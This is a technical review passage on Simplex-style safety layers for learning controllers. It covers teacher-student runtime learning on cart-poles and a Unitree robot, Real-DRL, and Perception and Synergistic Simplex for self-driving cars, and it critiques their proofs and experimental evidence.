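Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) returned to Simplex in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*. The advanced controller, called the student, is a Phy-DRL network that has trained in a simulator and continues to learn on the real plant. The baseline controller, called the teacher, takes over when the student brings the plant too close to the edge of the safety envelope, so the plant's safety no longer depends on whether the student's training succeeds. The teacher's actions also become training examples for the student.

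The decision module, called the coordinator, switches to the teacher when sᵀPs reaches a threshold ε below 1. The teacher computes new matrices A(s) and B(s) for the plant's current state instead of using the student's fixed linear model. For the robot, the student's model assumes that the body is level and facing straight ahead, while the teacher's model accounts for the body's actual tilt and heading.

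The teacher then computes a local safe region, which Cao and colleagues call an envelope patch, as follows:

1. It sets a nearby goal at χs, where s is the current state. With χ = 0.25, the value in both tests, a pole leaning at 0.4 radians would have a goal of 0.1 radians.
2. It draws an ellipsoid around that goal, with the current state on its boundary.
3. A solver finds the shape of the ellipsoid, P̂, and a control matrix, F̂, that should keep the plant inside the ellipsoid and move it towards the goal.
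4. The teacher applies the action F̂e, where e is the plant's deviation from the goal.

The solver usually takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. To avoid waiting for it during an emergency, the teacher runs in parallel with the student and keeps recomputing its solution from the latest state. Recomputing makes the baseline controller more adaptable than a fixed one, but also more complicated. Sha's earlier designs required proof that the simple component would always finish on time, and here that component includes a numerical solver. Cao and colleagues found the MATLAB version of the solver more consistent, but used the Python version on the robot because exchanging data with MATLAB caused delays.

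Once the teacher has taken over, it keeps control for a minimum time, τ. The proof guarantees that eᵀP̂e, a measure of the squared distance to the goal, shrinks by at least a factor β in each control period. To bring it from a starting value d down to a chosen value δ, the teacher therefore needs at least

τ ≥ (ln δ − ln d) / ln β

periods, rounded up. Both tests used τ = 10. With β = 0.95, ten periods would reduce the squared distance to about 60% of its starting value, and with β = 0.99 only to about 90%. These appear to be the settings for the cart-pole and the robot respectively, although the plant may recover faster than the guaranteed rate. The wait gives the student more room for error when it regains control, and also provides a series of safe examples.

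### What the student learns from the teacher

The student's action is the sum of a physics term and a learned term, and only the learned term can change. When the teacher is in control, the replay buffer therefore records

a_drl ← a_teacher − Fs

in place of the network's own output. If the teacher applies a force of 8 newtons and the student's physics term would have been 5, the buffer records 3, because that is what the network would have had to output to match the teacher.

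This resembles the substitution that failed in the pendulum experiment of Phan and colleagues. It probably works here for much the same reasons as in the microgrid tests of Damare and colleagues, because the student has already trained in a simulator and the buffer still contains the student's poor actions from before the switch, which receive lower safety rewards.

### What the teacher's proof assumes

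The proof assumes a bound on the part of the plant's behaviour that the teacher's model leaves out. If h(e) is this mismatch, then for any two points e₁ and e₂ in the local region,

(h(e₁) − h(e₂))ᵀP(h(e₁) − h(e₂)) ≤ κ(e₁ − e₂)ᵀP(e₁ − e₂)

Cao and colleagues set κ to 0.02. Since √0.02 is about 0.14, the mismatch at two points may differ by at most about 14% of the distance between them, with both measured using P. The bound has to hold only inside the local region, so it is weaker than a bound over the whole envelope. The researchers did not check in their experiments whether the real robot satisfied it. The group kept the same kind of assumption in its next robot paper, *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

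The proof also assumes that the mismatch is zero at the goal, which this bound does not guarantee. The bound limits how fast the mismatch changes from place to place, so it would allow a constant mismatch, such as one caused by a steady wind. On the cart-pole, the mismatch at the goal is generally not zero, because the teacher's formula gives no force there, but the pole may still be leaning and would start to fall. The proof therefore does not strictly apply to the cart-pole, even if the resulting error is small.

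A third assumption concerns the moment of switching. The local region is certain to lie inside the safety envelope if

(1 − χ)²ηε + χ²ε ≤ 0.5

where η, set to 1.1, limits how much P̂ can differ from P. The main text gives a threshold of 0.65 for the robot and the appendix gives 0.6, and both satisfy this condition. But the proof treats the plant as being exactly at the threshold when the teacher takes over. In practice the decision module checks at intervals, so the plant may already have gone past it. With these settings, the condition holds for envelope values up to about 0.73. If one bad action took the plant from 0.64 to 0.80 between checks, the proof would no longer guarantee a safe recovery.

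### Tests with a cart-pole and a real robot

For the cart-pole test, the student trained with random forces and a range of friction levels. Cao and colleagues then moved it to a second simulator with friction outside that range, which stood in for the real plant. They compared three controllers: the pre-trained student with no further learning, the student learning without a teacher, and the full system. They deliberately examined the learning systems after only two, three, four and five episodes, when the student was unlikely to have adapted. The full system stayed inside the envelope in every run they showed, while the other two controllers left it. Over five random seeds, the student's reward also rose faster and more steadily with the teacher than without.

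The other test used a real Unitree A1 robot. The student had trained in a simulator at a commanded speed of 0.6 m/s, with random delays and forces to prepare it for real conditions. It then had to walk at 0.35 m/s on the robot. The safety limits allowed a speed between 0 and 0.7 m/s, a height within 0.12 m of the target, a yaw of up to 0.2 radians and a turning rate of up to 0.3 radians per second. The threshold was 0.65, and each episode lasted 15 seconds.

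The pre-trained student broke the safety limits on the real robot, and so did a student that had learned there for 20 episodes without a teacher. The full system was safe in its first episode, before the student could have learned much, and in the 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th episodes, for which Cao and colleagues plotted the robot's height and speed. They switched the teacher off during the 20th episode, and the student walked safely by itself after only about five minutes of learning on the robot.

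This test is good evidence that the teacher can protect a real robot while a network learns, and that the network improves as a result. It is much weaker evidence about how reliable either of them is, because it involved one robot, one commanded speed and a handful of plotted episodes. The new speed was also slower than the training speed, which is a milder change than ice or rough ground. The run without the teacher lasted at most 15 seconds. A student that failed once a minute on average would have a good chance of finishing such a run without a fall, so the result does not justify removing the teacher permanently.

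## Learning on real robots and using machine-learning outputs in the safety layer, 2025 to 2026

Engineers usually design a Simplex system's baseline controller around a fixed model of the plant. In 2025 Sha's group argued that a fixed model suits outdoor robots poorly. Cai and colleagues pointed out that ice or rough ground can change a walking robot's motion so much that the model no longer describes it. The baseline controller may then fail just when the decision module hands it control. This objection applies to both Neural Simplex and Sha's original ellipsoids.

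The group addressed this by continually updating the model from the latest sensor readings, as the teacher that Cao and colleagues built in 2024 already did. Real-DRL, which Mao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, extends that design so that the student can start learning on the plant without earlier training.

### How the student learns in Real-DRL

The student controls the plant inside an inner zone, which engineers define by multiplying every safety limit by a factor η below 1. If a robot's speed may differ from the commanded speed by at most 1.5 m/s and η is 0.6, the teacher takes over when the difference reaches 0.9 m/s. The remaining 0.6 m/s allows for delays in computing and movement. The teacher gives control back as soon as the plant returns to the inner zone, whereas the 2024 teacher kept control for a fixed minimum time.

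Real-DRL has two replay buffers, one for the student's experience and one for the teacher's. Dangerous states are rare, so a learner that samples at random from a single buffer may seldom see them. Real-DRL instead sets the number of teacher samples in each training batch by the plant's current danger:

teacher samples = L(ρ₁V + ρ₂), rounded up, and at most L

Here L is the batch size, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are chosen constants, and V is the envelope value sᵀPs, which Real-DRL uses as its safety indicator. With L = 5, ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 and V = 0.5, the formula gives 2.5, so three of the five samples come from the teacher. At the edge of the envelope, where V = 1, all five do.

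The experiments used very different settings, and neither really tested a gradual increase in the teacher's share of the batch. On rough terrain, ρ₁ was 0.01 and ρ₂ was 0.05, so the share rose only from about 5% at the target to 6% at the edge of the envelope. On the cart-pole, ρ₁ was 10 and ρ₂ was 0.1, so the whole batch came from the teacher once V reached 0.09.

The published pseudocode also fails to store the student's action when that action takes the plant out of the inner zone. It stores only the teacher's response, although the main text implies that the student's buffer should contain the action. The omission matters because the pendulum networks of Phan and colleagues failed when their training data lacked their own mistakes. Real-DRL's student does store actions that moved the plant towards the boundary without crossing it, and those earn lower safety rewards.

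### The teacher's proof and its correction for model mismatch

The teacher still steers towards a nearby goal inside a local safe region, but its proof now assumes a limit on the size of the model mismatch instead of on how fast the mismatch changes from place to place. It requires hᵀPh ≤ κ throughout the region, where h is the mismatch and P now describes the local region. This allows for a steady wind, which the 2024 proof did not.

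If d is the squared distance to the goal, measured so that 1 is the edge of the local region, the proof gives

d_next < αd + (1 + 1/φ)κ

where α and φ are design constants. With the rough-terrain settings, α = 0.9, φ = 0.2 and κ = 0.0008, the right-hand side is 0.9d + 0.0048. Repeated steps therefore bring d down to about 0.048. The plant may never reach the goal exactly, but it only has to get back to the student's zone.

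The same settings break another of the theorem's conditions, which ensures that the local region contains the plant's state when the teacher takes over. The teacher took over at 60% of a safety limit and aimed for 9% of the limit (15% of the takeover value). The plant therefore started 51% of the limit away from the goal, but the region extended only 30%. The published settings for the real robot also fail one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore does not cover either test as described, though the teacher may still have worked well in both.

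Mao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure that the mismatch stays below κ in a snow squall or a natural disaster. They therefore added a correction:

1. The teacher predicts the plant's current state from its previous state and action.
2. It takes the difference between the measured and predicted states as an estimate of the mismatch.
3. If the estimate exceeds the assumed bound, it adds an action intended to cancel the mismatch.

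Suppose the model predicts that a robot will walk at 0.35 m/s, but a slope slows it to 0.30 m/s within one control period of 1/30 s. Cancelling the lost speed takes an extra forward acceleration of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 m/s². The published formula has the opposite sign, which would slow the robot further, so the sign is probably a misprint.

No theorem shows that this correction restores safety. It uses the mismatch from the previous period, so it comes too late to counter the first effect of a kick. It can directly cancel errors in the robot's velocity and turning rate, but not in its height or tilt. The added action could also exceed the limits that the proof sets for the teacher's commands.

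Updating the teacher takes computing time as well. The group wrote a faster solver in C, which needed about 14 ms on a desktop computer, 36 ms on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin and 150 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4. The robots' control period was 33 ms, so the solver took slightly more than one period on the Jetson and more than four on the Raspberry Pi. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) criticises earlier runtime-learning systems for relying on communication with remote computers, which limits where robots can use them.

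### Tests on a cart-pole and a real robot

Mao and colleagues removed parts of Real-DRL in cart-pole tests to see what each contributed. In one test, 90% of the student's experience came from familiar conditions and 10% from an unusual environment. After training, they turned off the teacher and tested the student in the unusual environment from five random starting states. The student trained with two buffers and danger-based sampling was clearly safer than one trained from a single buffer. The test changed both the buffers and the sampling rule, so it does not show which of them helped.

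In another test, with the same total storage, the student trained faster and more steadily and earned higher rewards when it learned from the teacher's actions than when it learned only from its own. With the teacher off in episode 5, the student kept the plant within the safety limits from all five starting states. By episode 50 it stayed much closer to the target, and the teacher rarely intervened after that.

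The real robot was again a Unitree A1 with a student trained in a simulator. As in the 2024 test, Phy-DRL alone broke the safety limits, with or without further learning on the robot, while the student with a teacher stayed within them. The researchers then added disturbances that the student had never met, in three combinations:

- random errors in the student's commands and a payload of about 4 lb (1.8 kg) dropped on the robot's back
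- random errors, a kick and a fault that interrupted the robot's computing or communication
- random errors and a sudden push from the side

In the videos, Real-DRL kept the robot safe in all three tests. The tests are hard for a walking robot and include physical shocks that a simulator might represent poorly. However, the group did not report how many times it tried each combination, so the videos don't show how often the system survives such shocks.

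### The rough-terrain comparison

For a comparison with other methods, the group simulated a Unitree Go2 robot crossing flat and then uneven ground, with stones, trees and unexpected ice. The robot had to visit four waypoints. A navigation program planned its route, and each method controlled its walking. The researchers tested the learned controllers after 4,500 training episodes:

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Time | Energy |
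|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRL with the older safety reward | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | Hit an obstacle | 1 | – | – |
| Standard runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Hit an obstacle | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

The teacher completed the course without any learning, so learning was not necessary for safety here. With the student added, Real-DRL took 18% less time and used 19% less energy than the teacher alone. Average power was nearly the same, so almost all of the energy saving came from finishing sooner.

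The teacher's success also supports the group's objection to fixed models. In a separate test on ground covered with random stones, a teacher with a fixed model failed, while one with an updating model stayed safe even when kicked. Neural Simplex and standard runtime assurance had fixed models in the main comparison, which may explain why they failed. If so, the remedy is a better baseline controller, which Neural Simplex could also use. The group did not test Neural Simplex with the updating teacher as its baseline controller, so the table does not show whether Real-DRL's way of learning is better.

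The table has one row per method and doesn't report the number of runs or error bars. Mao and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, so the results depend on how well they configured them. An earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues gives another reason for caution. On a similar simulated course, Phy-DRL reached all four waypoints in 56.6 s after 4,500 episodes, without a fall or collision, although their table marks the run as unsuccessful. The difference between the two results may be due to the ice added to the later course, or to chance.

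The teacher's safety proof covers quantities such as speed and body height, but not distance to obstacles such as trees. In the earlier experiment, the group's own student-and-teacher system hit an obstacle after 1,500 episodes. The limits for the later course were also very loose. They allowed the body's height to differ from its target by up to 0.6 m, compared with 0.15 m in the earlier paper, where the target height was 0.3 m. If the target was similar in the later test, a robot lying on the ground would still have been within the height limit.

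Independent evidence is scarce. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested eight learning algorithms, none of which used Simplex or a teacher, on simulated robots whose limbs or tasks changed during training. CPO, an established safe-learning method, completed 85% of a robot arm's tasks but tipped over a coffee mug more often when the task changed, even if it had already practised the new task. A method designed to remember safe behaviour avoided this but completed only 14% of the tasks.

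These results confirm that a network can lose safe behaviour when conditions change, which is a good reason to keep a teacher in place permanently. They do not show that Real-DRL solves the problem. Coursey and colleagues penalised safety violations instead of forbidding them, and they list strict safety limits as an open problem. Mao and colleagues did not measure forgetting.

### Perception Simplex

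All of these robot controllers rely on accurate measurements of the plant's state. A self-driving car usually also relies on neural networks to find the obstacles around it. If they miss a parked lorry, even a perfect braking controller will not brake for it.

Sha's group designed *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in which a neural network drives the car while a simpler program checks for obstacles that the network has missed. The program takes distance measurements from LiDAR, a laser sensor, and groups them by their geometry. Its designers proved that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

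This rule leads to a maximum safe speed. For example, if k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 m, the program is certain to detect a 1 m high obstacle within 40 m. Ignoring reaction time, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 m/s. Below the safe speed, the car can stop even if the network never detects the obstacle.

The program cannot tell what an obstacle is or which lane the obstacle is in. It can only respond with a full stop, so the car may stop unnecessarily for a vehicle parked beside its lane.

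### Letting the safety layer use a network's output

Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2026, reduces these unnecessary stops by letting the two parts of the system exchange information.

In one approach, the safety layer sends the missed obstacle to the driving software and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The proof is simple because the car only follows plans that have passed the check or brakes in a way that the designers already know to be safe.

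The other direction is more unusual, because the safety layer uses an unverified machine-learning output, in this case the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft normally prohibit this. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores those farther away.

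Their argument for an exception depends on how errors spread. Perception Simplex guarantees safety when the network's obstacle detection fails and everything else works. If lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection, the lane estimate stays correct when the network misses an obstacle. The safety layer then uses that estimate to determine which lane the obstacle is in and still brakes when necessary, so the original guarantee holds.

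The argument fails for upstream outputs, which feed into the obstacle detector. For example, if the network and the safety layer both looked for obstacles in sensor data cleaned by the same preprocessing program, one error in that program could hide an obstacle from both. The proof therefore excludes upstream outputs. It also excludes downstream outputs, which depend on the obstacle detector, because they would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

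When lane and obstacle detection fail together, neither design guarantees safety, but the new one carries more risk. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes an accident through the driving software, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle error does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The last column shows an example with f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5:

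| System | Accident probability when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 0.325 |
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 0.55 |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on these probabilities and on how often both functions fail at once.

### Errors with a shared cause

Joint failures are more likely in their test system than the word "independent" suggests, because both outputs came from TransFuser++, a single network trained to turn camera and LiDAR data into driving commands. Under the proof's definition, two functions are independent if neither feeds into the other, so two outputs of one network can qualify even if they share sensor data and many internal layers.

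An error in a shared layer could therefore make the network both miss a lorry and misplace the lane boundary. The safety layer would detect the lorry but might place it in the next lane and only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have stopped the car. The proof requires that the safety layer not use the shared layer directly, because the shared layer is upstream of obstacle detection, but the same error can still reach the safety layer through the lane estimate.

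Shared causes can greatly raise the risk that both functions fail at once. If each function fails independently in one of every 1,000 situations, both fail in one of every million. If half of each function's failures come from a shared cause, both fail in about one of every 2,000. The theorem remains correct because it covers only cases in which lane detection works, but many of the network's worst failures may fall outside those cases.

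Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, since a lane error could send it into oncoming traffic. This is a fair reason to leave lane errors out of the original guarantee, but a weaker one for letting them affect emergency braking. A separate lane detector with its own sensors would make the independence assumption more plausible.

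### Driving tests and their assumptions

The researchers tested the lane-based safety layer in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each system and situation. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | Average time when completed |
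|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in every run | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Using lane information raised the share of runs completed beside a harmless obstacle from 10% to 70%, with no collisions. Synergistic Simplex still braked when the lane estimate placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. A run ended if the car came to a full stop, so the test did not measure whether the car could have continued. An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only parked obstacles, clear weather and roads without traffic.

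TransFuser++ cannot accept a request for a new plan, so the researchers tested replanning with different driving software in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) that had a missed obstacle in its lane. To succeed, the planner had to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The researchers compared this result with the CARLA runs, where no car with a safety layer got past the obstacle. They did not report nuPlan runs without the safety layer's messages, so the result does not show how much those messages helped. No system has yet used both kinds of communication.

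The tests also assumed correct lane detection, so they did not cover cases where both outputs fail. The guarantee also requires working sensors and stationary obstacles. It still holds if obstacles are moving away from the car, because that leaves more room to stop, so Bansal and colleagues consider it suitable for highways that separate opposing traffic. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that crosses at a junction.
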